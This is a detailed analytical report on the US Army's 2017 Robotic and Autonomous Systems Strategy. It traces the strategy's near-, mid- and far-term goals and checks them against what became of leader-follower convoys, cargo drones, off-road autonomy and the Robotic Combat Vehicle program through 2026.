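# The US Army's 2017 Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy and its objectives to 2040

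## What the strategy set out to do, and by when

The US Army published *The U.S. Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* in March 2017. The strategy describes how the Army meant to bring robots and self-driving machines into its ground forces between then and 2040, and which kinds it wanted first. The Army calls these machines robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), which include ground vehicles and aircraft that are robotic, autonomous or both. The strategy sets separate priorities for the near term (2017–2020), mid term (2021–2030) and far term (2031–2040).

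The strategy came from the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which writes the Army's doctrine and runs its schools. TRADOC's Army Capabilities Integration Center (ARCIC), which worked out what future units would need, led the drafting.

### From wartime purchases to a published text

The Army's first ground robots in Afghanistan and Iraq were remotely driven machines for finding and disposing of bombs, sent in response to urgent requests from the field. The Army bought most of its robots with contingency funds, the temporary money that pays for a war. Robert Sadowski, then the Army's chief roboticist, concluded in an undated set of slides, *Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*, that the Army had to move robots into programs of record to keep them for good. Such programs have an approved requirement and their own line in the budget. He described the coming document as a strategy "rather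 than an itemized list of things to purchase", which largely explains why it is vague about numbers.

In a March 2016 interview, ARCIC's director, Lt. Gen. H.R. McMaster, said that the strategy was in "the final stages of editing" and that it pursued "six main things". Part of the interview survives in DSIAC's *Army Putting Finishing Touches on Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2016), a page from a Defense Department information service. Editing took another year, and the six aims became five. The first public version, U.S. Army (2016), is dated 30 September 2016 and marked "draft and predecisional". ARCIC circulated it a few days later at the annual show of the Association of the US Army, according to Defense News' *Army details draft robotics and autonomous systems strategy at AUSA* (2016). A second U.S. Army draft, undated and with numbered lines, has a foreword by the Vice Chief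 of Staff, Gen. Daniel Allyn, who warned that delivering these systems "will not be easy". This draft is probably the later of the two, because it shares minor wording with the final version that the September draft lacks.

TRADOC released the final 30-page strategy on 8 March 2017 (Kimmons, 2017, *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*). According to the trade outlet C4ISRNET, the strategy was meant to give the Army's scattered robotics efforts a common framework, direct future spending, and identify technologies that were nearly mature.

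Little of substance seems to have changed between the drafts and the final strategy. The near term began in 2016 in both drafts and in 2017 in the final. The goal for exoskeletons, powered or spring-assisted frames that soldiers wear to carry weight, may also have been weakened, though the evidence is thin. The draft's list of mid-term priorities has the Army lightening the load "with exoskeleton capabilities". In IDGA's *The Army's Priorities for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*, a conference organizer's 2018 summary of the final, the goal is only to invest in new programs to pursue such capabilities, which is much easier to meet. But the draft's running text already had the weaker phrase, and the Army's own 2024 slides still had the stronger one.

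### Why the Army wanted robots, and for what

The Army gave three reasons for urgency in its draft. Enemies were acting faster and from farther away, they were using more robots, and future fighting would be in crowded cities where radio links would be close to failing. The aim throughout was "overmatch", the military term for a clear advantage over an opponent.

The Army Science Board, a committee of independent advisers, had meanwhile made a more specific case. It studied the subject in 2016 at the request of the Secretary of the Army, with TRADOC's commander as sponsor. Its report, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems of Systems Architecture* (2017), argues that a vehicle without a crew needs no crew protection, so it can be smaller, lighter and cheaper for the same effect, and a commander can use it in ways nobody would try with people aboard. The board applied this reasoning to a 25-ton robotic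 tank with the firepower of an M1A2 Abrams, intended for brigades that ride in lighter Stryker vehicles, and to cheap loitering drones that would suppress enemy air defenses. It was less confident about American superiority, because the underlying technology was available everywhere, private investment would probably far exceed military spending, and any lasting advantage would depend on how an army used its machines as well as on the machines themselves. The board recommended a "campaign of learning" by experiment and a senior committee to write requirements.

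The strategy itself has five capability objectives. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018), a briefing for Congress, reproduces them from the final text:

- Increase situational awareness, meaning what soldiers know about the ground and the enemy around them. Machines would watch wide areas for long periods and go where crewed systems often cannot.
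- Lighten soldiers' physical and cognitive workloads. Machines would carry equipment, and software would collect and rank information for leaders who have too much of it.
- Sustain the force, which is the Army's term for supply. Unmanned trucks and aircraft would move goods through every stage, up to the most forward resupply points.
- Facilitate movement and maneuver. Robots would help units get past obstacles and would extend the area in which they can fight.
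- Protect the force by putting more distance between soldiers and enemy fire, and fewer soldiers in convoys.

Three technologies were meant to support all five objectives. The most important is autonomy, which the Army's draft defined as "the level of independence that humans grant a system" to carry out a given task in a stated environment. By this definition, a truck can be autonomous on a paved road but not in a field, so calling a vehicle autonomous means little without specifying the task and environment.

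The strategy defines artificial intelligence as computers doing work that would otherwise take a human mind, such as perception, conversation and decision-making. The Congressional Research Service confirms that this definition is in the final version. The Army expected artificial intelligence to help with driving off-road and with reducing masses of data to information a commander could act on. Common control means using one software package to run many kinds of ground and air machines, so that one soldier can handle several robots with one controller. The Army also wanted to own the technical architecture and to buy common vehicles with interchangeable payloads. The draft's example is a medium-sized robot that carries supplies on one mission and a chemical sensor on the next.

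These definitions did not end disagreement over terms. A year after publication, the consultant Matt Dooley complained that the meaning of autonomy "still largely depends on who we ask" and that, without agreed terms, the Army could not define success when a system arrived (Lee, 2018). In December 2018 the Army approved a requirements document containing a fuller definition, which Hatfield (2019) set out for industry in *Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Portfolio*. Under this definition, autonomy is a spectrum that the Army can adjust to the mission, the risk and the degree of teamwork between people and machines.

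### Priorities and money for each period

The table gives the final text's priorities as the Congressional Research Service lists them, grouped by objective. The labels in the second-to-last row come from the draft.

| | Near term (2017–2020) | Mid term (2021–2030) | Far term (2031–2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | More of it for soldiers on foot in small units | Smaller, more advanced machines; swarming | Persistent reconnaissance by swarms |
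| Soldiers' load | Lighter physical load for soldiers on foot | Exoskeleton capabilities | No separate priority |
| Supply | Automated ground resupply | Fully automated convoys | Autonomous cargo delivery by air |
| Movement and maneuver | Better route clearance | Unmanned combat vehicles and advanced payloads | Further advances in unmanned combat vehicles |
| Protection | Better bomb-disposal robots and payloads | No separate priority | No separate priority |
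| Label in the draft | Realistic | Feasible | Visionary |
| Funding in 2017 | Partly in current budgets | Budget lines submitted | Limited research and development money |

The order reflects how the Army expected autonomy to spread, first to convoy trucks on roads and then from those trucks to combat vehicles. The Army called autonomy a "gateway technology" in the draft and expected to put it into all ground vehicles once the technology was available.

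The labels "realistic", "feasible" and "visionary" indicate confidence to some extent, but they also reflect how much funding the goals had. Existing budgets already covered part of the near-term goals. For the mid term, the Army had included research and procurement lines in the budget then under consideration, which was a nonbinding request. For the far term, it had planned only limited research and development funds. A goal for 2028 therefore depended on a decade of future annual budgets.

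Actual spending rose steeply at first. Hatfield, who headed the robotics branch of the Army's programming office (G-8), put the robotics portfolio at $17 million in fiscal year 2015, $113 million in 2016, $120 million in 2017 and $327 million in 2019, with $353 million requested for 2020. The largest proportional increase came before the strategy was published, so the strategy cannot explain all of the growth. Lee reported in 2018 that Hatfield expected growth to slow. *From drone swarms to exoskeletons, Army charts path for robotic future* (Army Times, 2024) gives figures that fit that expectation, with $335 million in the 2021 budget and $480 million requested for 2025. The article gives $7 million for 2015, compared with Hatfield's $17 million, so the two series probably count different things.

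### The expected steps in autonomy

The U.S. Army draft describes four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest. A cable connects a tethered system to its operator or vehicle. A person continuously drives a teleoperated system from a distance, seeing through its cameras or other sensors. A semi-autonomous system does some tasks alone, such as following the vehicle ahead, while a person handles the rest. A fully autonomous system carries out its assigned task without immediate human intervention, while people handle only planning and oversight.

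In 2016, by the Army's account, most of its ground and air machines were between teleoperation and semi-autonomy. Maj. Gen. William Hix, the Army's director of strategy, plans and policy, told Defense News that soldiers had to watch a robot almost continuously and that sensors were not yet good enough to keep it from mistaking a river for a road. The Army planned on optionally manned vehicles, in which a person could take over the difficult parts until the software improved.

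The draft calls off-road driving the greatest technological challenge for unmanned combat vehicles. The Congressional Research Service explains why, drawing on the robotics researcher M.L. Cummings. A drone can navigate with satellite positioning, radar and a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones. A driverless car must also track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and predict where each will be in a few seconds. A military vehicle going cross-country must also avoid barbed wire, minefields and antitank ditches, and use the terrain to hide from enemy fire. Commercial companies were solving the problem of road driving for their own customers and had little reason to work on off-road driving. Sadowski's slides similarly contrasted the structured, permissive world of civilian driving with a battlefield where the enemy jams satellite signals.

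The draft says that "full autonomy is not achieved in the mid-term", yet one of its mid-term priorities is fully automated convoys, which would reach "full autonomy" when the soldier is taken out of the lead truck. The two statements are consistent only if the convoy claim covers only supply trucks moving among armed escorts, and the denial is about RAS in general. This is the most natural reading, and it makes the goal for 2030 less ambitious than the phrase "full autonomy" suggests. The goal for unmanned combat vehicles was less ambitious still. Their first versions were to be optionally manned, teleoperated or semi-autonomous, and the Army said it would put prototypes out for testing without waiting for perfect off-road navigation.

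In the draft, the Army also "seeks to maintain human control over all autonomous systems" by keeping people "in-the-loop or on-the-loop". A person in the loop makes the final decision on whether the machine proceeds; the draft's example is lethal systems. On the loop, the machine acts by itself and a person can step in, as with an automated vehicle. Sadowski was firmer in the week of the release, telling Kimmons that people would stay in charge of any lethal decision.

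"Seeks to" expresses an aim. The governing rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service read this in 2018 as ruling out fully autonomous weapons. That reading looks too strong, because an Army briefing on the directive, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)* (Hatfield, 2024), shows a special approval path under the directive alongside the ordinary acquisition rules. The special path would be pointless if such weapons were forbidden. The promise of a human decision also seems hard to keep in the far term the draft describes, when armed robots work "alone or in pairs" deep in enemy territory. A person can make the final decision there only if the radio link holds, and failing radio links were among the Army's reasons for writing the strategy.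 The strategy proposed redundant communications but gave no detail on what an armed machine should do when they fail.

### Two scenes set in 2025

The strategy's most checkable claims are in two short stories set in specific years. In the first, squads and platoons fight in a city in 2025 with small robots beside them and drones overhead. A vehicle called the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport carries their supplies, extra weapons, a power source and other ground robots. Kimmons describes the same scene in the final version, including the rucksacks on the vehicle and the aircraft that warn of nearby enemies. According to the draft, such equipment would also reduce the need for the traditional six attackers per defender in urban combat. That claim could be tested only in a war, but anyone can check whether squads had the vehicle by 2025.

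The second scene, from the U.S. Army draft, opens in April 2025 with an invasion of an ally's capital. An American armored brigade flies in and collects its vehicles from stocks already in the region. Leader-follower convoys, in which driverless trucks follow a truck driven by a soldier, then haul fuel, ammunition and repair parts to the brigade over 700 miles. The trucks use short-range radio and software to keep together. Because the convoys need fewer drivers, there is room for combat soldiers to arrive earlier. The fictional invasion illustrates a prediction that by the spring of 2025 the Army would have such trucks in working units and could send them that far.

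Both scenes are set five years after the near term ended, although the squad's equipment carrier and the leader-follower trucks were part of the near-term plans. The Army apparently expected equipment it paid for by 2020 to reach ordinary units around the mid-2020s.

### What kind of forecast this is

The draft assigns no probability to any goal and includes few quantities. Apart from the 700 miles and the six-to-one ratio, the clearest figures are for a resupply drone under study with the Marine Corps, which was to carry 200 to 300 pounds for 75 miles. The draft omits the number of vehicles, the units that would get them, their off-road speed and their price.

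It also mixes intentions with predictions. "The Army invests in automated ground resupply convoys" is an intention, which the Army could fulfil by spending money. The claim that swarms of robots will unpack themselves ahead of an attack is a prediction about technology. The conclusion describes the strategy as a "call to commit time, talent, and resources". This is an appeal to the people who set budgets, so the Army had reason to be optimistic about dates. If a milestone slips, readers can't tell from the text whether the technology was immature, Congress refused funding or the Army changed its mind.

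The strategy's dates were imprecise. Sadowski had earlier put autonomous convoys in 2020–2025 and robots in combined-arms maneuver in 2030–2035, and the published version widened such five-year windows to ten. The Army Science Board took "near term" to mean seven to ten years, which would end between 2023 and 2026 if counted from 2016, while the strategy's near term ended in 2020. In 2018 Maj. Mike Dvorak, ARCIC's robotics chief, told a conference that the strategy "was pretty broad" and did not specify "what we're going to get and when". Lee reported that Dvorak promised a more detailed roadmap to 2035 and said the strategy's horizon should move out to 2052 to match the review in which Army leaders allocate resources.

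The Army kept using these dates, so it seems fair to hold it to them. In July 2024, Hatfield was still presenting the three periods and their priorities unchanged, with a note that an update would follow in fiscal year 2025. That autumn he said he did not expect the priorities to change.

Whether the Army met its early goals depends heavily on how generously one reads the verbs. Through 2020, in the draft's words, the Army "matures concepts and initiates or continues programs", so a program that had only started counts as a success. Army Times reported in 2024 that the Army had met its early goals, including automating some parts of ground resupply. The newspaper's evidence on convoys was that soldiers had run 2,000 unmanned miles by 2021, which shows that a prototype worked but not whether any ordinary unit had one.

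A stricter test is whether the Army has fielded the capability described, meaning that it issued the equipment to ordinary units for regular use. The other three possible outcomes are that the Army only prototyped the capability (trials by soldiers included), that it cancelled the work, or that the goal is not yet due. The near-term deadline passed at the end of 2020 and the deadline for the two scenes passed in 2025, while the mid term runs to the end of 2030 and the far term to 2040. A contract or a budget line does not count as fielding, and neither does a teleoperated machine where the goal was an autonomous one. If a program is cancelled, its goal counts as cancelled only if no other program is pursuing the same capability within the period.

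## Driverless supply trucks and cargo aircraft

The Army expected supply convoys to be the first successful use of driverless vehicles. In the near term it planned semi-autonomous leader-follower convoys, and by the end of 2030 it wanted the soldiers out of the lead truck too. It also planned to start programs for medium and large cargo drones in that decade. By 2040, in the words of the U.S. Army draft, "entire logistics efforts are automated". Autonomous aircraft would carry containers and packaged loads to forward areas so that units rely less on crewed helicopters.

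The Army planned to build robotic combat vehicles on the same technology as its driverless supply trucks. *Building a foundation for MUMT* (Ernat, 2018), a set of slides from the Army's vehicle research center, described a common software architecture and a library of modules that the government could give to any contractor. The Army would then not have to buy similar software for each vehicle, and would develop the basic truck software into software for "more complex tactical, weaponized systems". In the draft, the Army also expected to save on integration and training.

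Much of this reasoning holds up, since any driverless vehicle needs electronic controls, sensors and a way to stop for obstacles. But a truck in a convoy follows a route that a person has just driven. Even a perfect convoy would not have solved the strategy's hardest technical problem, which is getting a combat vehicle to find its own way across ground that nobody has driven. The Army still hopes to reuse the technology. It planned to test commercial autonomy kits on infantry vehicles in May 2026, partly so that it could transfer them to other vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*.

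### How a leader-follower convoy works

A driver and a truck commander ride in the lead truck. The driver chooses the path and deals with traffic and bad ground. The trucks that follow have no one aboard. Each has an autonomy kit made up of sensors, computers, software and "by-wire" control, which lets a computer operate the truck through electrical signals.

The soldiers link the trucks electronically. On the move, short-range radios connect the followers to the leader, and onboard software steers each follower along the leader's path and controls its speed and its distance from the truck in front. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect obstacles. If a follower meets an obstacle its software can't handle, it halts and a person has to take over.

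Commercial driver-assistance systems of the time depended on painted lane markings, according to *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021). The Army used the same kinds of commercial sensors but had software written for unpaved roads and open ground.

The Army wanted nine followers behind each lead vehicle but got four. With nine, three soldiers in an armored escort vehicle could lead a whole squad's worth of loaded cargo trucks. Johnson and colleagues expected that version only in the 2030s. Four followers would still cut the crew of a five-truck convoy from ten soldiers, two in each cab, to two.

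### Expedient Leader Follower, 2017–2023

The Army became interested in driverless convoys because roadside bombs killed truck crews in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2017 it set up Expedient Leader Follower, a project to give soldiers prototype trucks while the Army worked out its formal requirements. The Army's fiscal year 2019 budget included money to prepare for a regular acquisition program.

The vehicle was the Palletized Load System, a heavy truck made by Oshkosh Defense that loads and unloads its own cargo. Microwave Journal reported that Oshkosh won a $49 million contract to install an initial 70 autonomy kits, with an option for up to 150. Robotic Research made the kits.

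Under the plan in Ernat's slides, soldiers would receive 70 trucks for a one-year trial starting in the summer of 2019. Soldiers of the 41st Transportation Company were practicing with the system at Fort Polk, Louisiana, by March 2020, but the yearlong trial didn't begin until that September. The Army equipped all 60 of the company's trucks. This was a trial of prototypes by an ordinary unit rather than regular issue, although Johnson and colleagues called it "fielding". A team from the Army's modernization command was on site to collect data and work out how doctrine and training would have to change.

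Fort Polk is home to the Joint Readiness Training Center, where visiting brigades fight mock battles. The 41st normally supported those brigades from outside the exercise area. In late summer or early fall 2021, the Army planned to send one of the 41st's squads inside to run convoys of one leader and four followers. Four more truck companies would join the existing two in fiscal year 2023, and every truck in all six would have the kit, for a total of 360 trucks at 60 per company. From 2027, the kit would also fit other types of truck.

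None of that expansion took place under the project. In mid-2023 the Army confirmed that it was shutting the project down, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*. Oshkosh and Robotic Research received contracts to wind it up, and the trucks were to return to the force as ordinary vehicles with drivers. Robotic Research put its own funding at $53.1 million over the previous 60 months.

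The Army's stated reason was that it wanted to look for commercial systems instead of developing its own. Officials later said this would let the Army keep pace with industry. The public explanations include no breakdown rate, accident record or count of how often soldiers had to take over, so it is unclear whether the trucks had performed badly. Johnson and colleagues had written in 2021 that the trucks could drive on any surface in any conditions "as if every truck had a full crew operating it". One of the three authors commanded the test company and another was the official in charge of the requirement, and they were writing before the squad went into the mock battle, so it would be unwise to treat their description as a test result.

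### Why an army convoy is harder to automate

There were good technical reasons for caution. RAND, a research organization, studied automated convoys for the Army and summarized the results in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020). Developers had mainly tested self-driving technology on well-kept roads with standard signs and markings, but an Army convoy may have to drive on poor roads or none, through herds of animals and under fire.

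A self-driving vehicle usually stops for safety when it cannot determine how to proceed. For a commercial truck, this mostly just causes a delay, but in a convoy under threat, one halted truck can hold up the others and leave them all exposed. An enemy can also force a stop by blocking the road or attacking the software. McKay (2020), the study's lead author, expected that it might be many years before trucks without crews could handle rough terrain or an attack.

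RAND compared three ways of using the technology with ordinary practice:

| Convoy | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|
| Every follower has one soldier, who monitors the automated driving | 28% |
| A crewed truck leads driverless followers | 37% |
| Every truck is driverless | 78% |

The last figure is presumably below 100% because escorts would still have crews. RAND recommended beginning with one soldier in each follower, who could take the wheel when the software failed. That arrangement already offered about three-quarters of the benefit of leader-follower. McKay judged it ready for cities and highways, and thought it could soon be ready for trails. Meanwhile, the Army could gain experience to prepare for driverless followers.

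Even this would have required new skills. Soldiers still in the convoy would have had more to watch, and the lead crew might have had to manage the trucks behind it while watching for the enemy. The Army would have needed more experienced drivers and fewer beginners. Leader-follower and the program that replaced it both kept the original aim of empty cabs. According to the figures, most of the safety gain comes only when the lead trucks are empty as well, which helps explain why the Army kept the larger goal.

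### The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System

The replacement program is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Army sought a supplier through the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office ran a competition, Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit Systems (GEARS), for kits to make existing military trucks driverless. A winner had to be able to convert up to six vehicles within 12 months and 50 or more within 30 months. The Army wanted the kits to support convoy driving, teleoperation, and waypoint navigation, in which a truck follows a route planned by soldiers.

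In December 2023, Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research won agreements worth $14.8 million to build four prototypes each (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). The Army would keep up to two of the companies, which would each add two prototypes for formal tests, and then choose one to build 35 more. That would give the first unit 41 trucks, fewer than the 60 that the 41st had at Fort Polk. Robotic Research had made the kits for the old project, so the turn to commercial suppliers was not a complete break from it.

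The date for the first unit has moved repeatedly. In February 2024 Bruner, the Army's project manager, gave fiscal year 2026 as the target in slides. By early 2025 the target was fiscal year 2027, and only Carnegie and Forterra, formerly Robotic Research, remained, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27*. Maj. Gen. Michelle Donahue, who commanded the Army's sustainment center, said in February 2025 that fielding was 12 to 18 months away. She warned in Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* that it could take 24 months if Congress kept the Pentagon on stopgap funding and the Army couldn't pay for tests.

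Two later reports give different dates for the prototypes because one came out before the Army chose its supplier and the other came out after. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*, which is undated but seems to be from the first months of 2026, put the first prototypes in early fiscal year 2028, or the last months of 2027. The Army then chose its supplier sooner than planned, picking Carnegie Robotics by early May 2026. Its latest plan, reported in Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, was to issue prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, or about spring 2027.

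The Army has also prepared to buy in quantity. On 21 May 2026 it asked only Carnegie to propose terms, by 12 June, for a ten-year production contract, according to Army Contracting Command's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). Expedient Leader Follower never got this far, although requesting a proposal does not itself field any trucks.

If the schedule holds, a truck company will start trying out the new prototypes between six and seven years after the 41st began its yearlong trial. The prototypes may resemble the earlier system. Bruner described one soldier leading four driverless trucks, which is the same number of followers as in 2020 but one fewer person in the lead truck. The strategy's goal for 2030 is a convoy with nobody in the lead truck. Waypoint navigation could be a step towards that, because a truck on a planned route does not need a leader. The Army would have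 less than four years from the first unit's trial to make waypoint navigation work in convoys and issue it.

### What existed in April 2025

In April 2025 the Army had no unit able to run the 700-mile supply convoys in the strategy's fictional war. It had begun returning the Fort Polk trucks to ordinary driving two years earlier. Under the 2023 plan, the two companies still in the competition would have had at most a dozen prototypes between them. The Army planned to use some of these trucks in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025 and then have soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division try them. Formal tests were due to begin that summer.

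Army Times reported that soldiers in the trial had logged 2,000 unmanned miles by 2021. On the fictional 700-mile journey, one leader with four unmanned followers would cover 2,800 unmanned truck-miles. If the newspaper counted each truck's miles separately, that single small convoy would cover more unmanned miles than the whole trial had recorded by then, and a brigade needs many convoys.

The scene also assumed that driverless trucks would leave room for combat soldiers to arrive earlier, but that assumption had already weakened. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Army was not developing the technology to shrink its truck companies. Drivers who were no longer needed in the cab would crew escort vehicles, rest or do other work. Trucks could then run around the clock, and Donahue expected the new system to raise truck companies' sustained deliveries by 50 percent. That increase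 would be useful, but it would not free many places on the first aircraft. If the test is whether ordinary units had been issued the capability, the Army did not achieve what the scene described for 2025, because it had only prototyped it.

### Other driverless vehicles on trial in 2026

Heavy trucks don't normally carry supplies all the way to the fighting. In 2026 the Army started Project SUSTAINMENT to cover part of the remaining distance with medium-sized robotic vehicles that deliver close to the front line. The project has absorbed an earlier plan for a medium-sized carrier, according to Molinelli's *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT* (2026). Five companies have 18-month contracts: American Rheinmetall, AM General, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics and Stratom. Rheinmetall's entry uses a truck from Harbinger, a maker of electric and hybrid vehicles, and driving software from Forterra.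 Stratom is working on automated loading and unloading. Without this, a driverless truck still needs people waiting at its destination. The Army wants units to start testing the vehicles between January and March 2027. A separate competition covers smaller machines that carry supplies the last stretch to the infantry, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026).

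The Army is testing self-driving cars and vans for errands on base at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood, Texas. Five teams have reached the current stage, and up to $30 million in prize money is available, according to *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026). Vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November. People were to drive them for the first few weeks to map approved routes, which avoid the airfield and ammunition points. Tests with a safety driver aboard were to follow before any driverless trips. The vehicles could eventually replace some of the Defense Department's more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, which would spare soldiers a good deal of driving. They would do little to meet the strategy's convoy goal, because a mapped road on a guarded base has almost none of the difficulties that RAND described.

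Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reported on 2 December 2026 that the Army would test supply robots at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. The commander of the 11th Airborne Division, which trains for Arctic war, said in Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* that supply is the division's biggest problem. Equipment breaks at minus 40 degrees, and a robot that fails in the Arctic may leave soldiers to recover both the machine and its load. The trials had not yet taken place when Peck wrote, so they provide no evidence yet on whether the robots can work in extreme cold.

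### Cargo drones

The Army's goals for cargo aircraft were further off than those for trucks. With the Marine Corps, it was studying a resupply drone called Joint Automated Aerial Resupply, which was to start with loads of 200 to 300 pounds over 75 miles. That is enough for urgent ammunition or medical supplies, but far less than the containers the Army hoped to move by air in the far term. Such a drone would need more than 100 flights to move the load of one Palletized Load System truck, which carries about 16.5 tons.

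Army engineers saw trucks and drones as parts of one supply system from early on. *US and UK Armies lead the way in world-first for robotic vehicles* describes an American and British demonstration in Michigan that used driverless convoys together with unmanned aircraft and a remotely driven vehicle. Ernat's 2018 diagram of the truck program also showed drones dropping supplies at outposts.

In February 2026 the Army still presented autonomous cargo aircraft mostly as an aim. *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (Gibbs and Keller, 2026), a briefing from the office responsible for Army robots, listed heavy-lift drones and autonomous helicopter resupply alongside driverless convoys. It named no aircraft and gave no payload, range or delivery date for either the drones or the helicopters.

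In April 2026 the Marine Corps awarded Sikorsky a $15.5 million development contract for a medium resupply aircraft, an uncrewed version of the Robinson R66 helicopter with Sikorsky's autonomy system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and Robinson Unmanned Secure U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026). The Army might eventually buy or adapt such an aircraft, since the two services worked together on the earlier drone, but this contract doesn't count as Army progress. The Army has until the end of 2030 to start its own medium and large programs and until 2040 to make autonomous air delivery routine.

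## Unmanned combat vehicles and breaching machines

The strategy scheduled unmanned combat vehicles about ten years after driverless convoys; a combat vehicle can't rely on following a lead truck. By 2020 the Army planned to improve route clearance (finding and removing mines and bombs along a road) and to fund research on off-road driving. The first unmanned combat vehicles, due between 2021 and 2030, could still rely partly or wholly on a human driver. Only those due between 2031 and 2040 had to "move and maneuver autonomously", according to the U.S. Army draft.

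The Army promised little more than to spend money on its 2020 goals, so it could hardly miss them. The 2030 goal is easier to check because it is for ordinary units to have an unmanned combat vehicle by then.

### The robotic wingman plan

On 23 March 2017, two weeks after the strategy came out, Dvorak's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2017) gave a more exact timetable, a draft plan for a "robotic wingman", an armed robot that would fight alongside crewed vehicles.

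| Period | Vehicle | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | M113 troop carrier or Humvee | Teleoperation with some additions |
| 2023–2035 | Existing combat vehicles | Semi-autonomous: following a leader, driving between waypoints, avoiding obstacles |
| 2035–2045 | Purpose-built vehicle | Fully autonomous, but a person still operates the weapons remotely |

The last stage runs five years past the strategy's 2040 horizon, so the two timetables agree only if fully autonomous wingmen arrive early in that stage. Under the plan, the Army would test its software on existing vehicles for almost 20 years and pay for a purpose-built one only when the software could drive by itself.

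A gun on an unmanned vehicle has to reload itself, switch between types of ammunition and carry more rounds. Somebody in a crewed vehicle also has to control the robot, and the Army planned an experiment at Fort Benning in the summer of 2017 to see whether the loader in an Abrams tank could do this.

### Why off-road driving is hard

Dvorak listed dust, water, vegetation, moving objects and "negative obstacles" (ditches, holes and other drops) among the problems for a wingman's sensors. A rock sticks up and reflects a laser pulse, but a sensor mounted low on a vehicle may not detect a ditch until the vehicle is close. Dust can register as a solid object on a laser sensor. Tall grass can look like a wall even when a tracked vehicle could drive through it, and it can hide a boulder that would stop the vehicle. The surface of a stream shows little about its depth.

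A remote driver can interpret some of this better than software can, but the driver sees through only a few cameras, can't feel the ground, and gets the picture late. Dvorak's slides put the practical speed at about 20 to 25 mph. At 25 mph a vehicle travels 18 feet in half a second, so even a short delay can put it in a ditch before the driver reacts. The Army therefore wanted the vehicle to handle some of the driving, and the weapon mount some of the aiming, without waiting for the operator.

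The Army was still disappointed with off-road driving software when it assessed the technology in June 2024, and one official concluded that "industry is nowhere near where people think", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025).

The most encouraging results come from DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. In 2024, its off-road program, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), moved its software onto a 12-ton, 20-foot tracked vehicle (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024). In the final experiment, at Fort Irwin, the team showed that it could quickly retrain the software for new terrain, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. The program was finishing by January 2026, after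 four years of experiments with Army and Marine units. DARPA said the program had produced reusable software for driving off-road at speed without satellite positioning (Inside Unmanned Systems, *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*).

This is DARPA's account of its own program, and a successful experiment doesn't establish how often a vehicle would get stuck over weeks of ordinary use. Still, the software had at least 18 more months of development than the products that disappointed the Army in 2024. Two companies that grew out of RACER, Field AI and Overland AI, now sell off-road autonomy software, and Overland AI has since won several of the Army contracts described below.

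### The Robotic Combat Vehicle, 2019–2025

The Army's main attempt to meet the 2030 goal was the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). Soldiers in nearby crewed vehicles would control the RCVs, which would scout ahead and guard the flanks of armored units. The Army hoped that better software would eventually let one soldier control several RCVs. A January 2019 plan obtained by the Congressional Research Service called for three versions.

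| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Up to 10 tons | 10–20 tons | 20–30 tons |
| Transport | One per helicopter | One per C-130 cargo plane | Two per C-17 cargo plane |
| Firepower | Self-defense weapons, antitank missiles or recoilless weapons | Enough to defeat light to medium armor | Enough to defeat any known armored vehicle |
| Attitude to losses | Expendable | More survivable than the Light | As survivable as a crewed vehicle |

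The Heavy resembled the 25-ton robotic tank that the Army Science Board had proposed, but the Army began with the smaller versions. In January 2020 it announced that QinetiQ North America would build four Lights and Textron four Mediums, all for experiments. At that point the RCV was not a program of record.

Wallace and Mills (2021), two officials working on the Army's combat vehicles, argued in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* that the Army should field ground robots quickly, without waiting for full autonomy. The strategy's draft had taken the same position on prototypes. Soldiers had experimental RCVs from 2022 and took them to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin in 2023.

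In August 2023 the Army's acquisition chief said the Army would concentrate on the Light version and postpone the Medium. By March 2024 it had replaced the three versions with a single vehicle on a common chassis.

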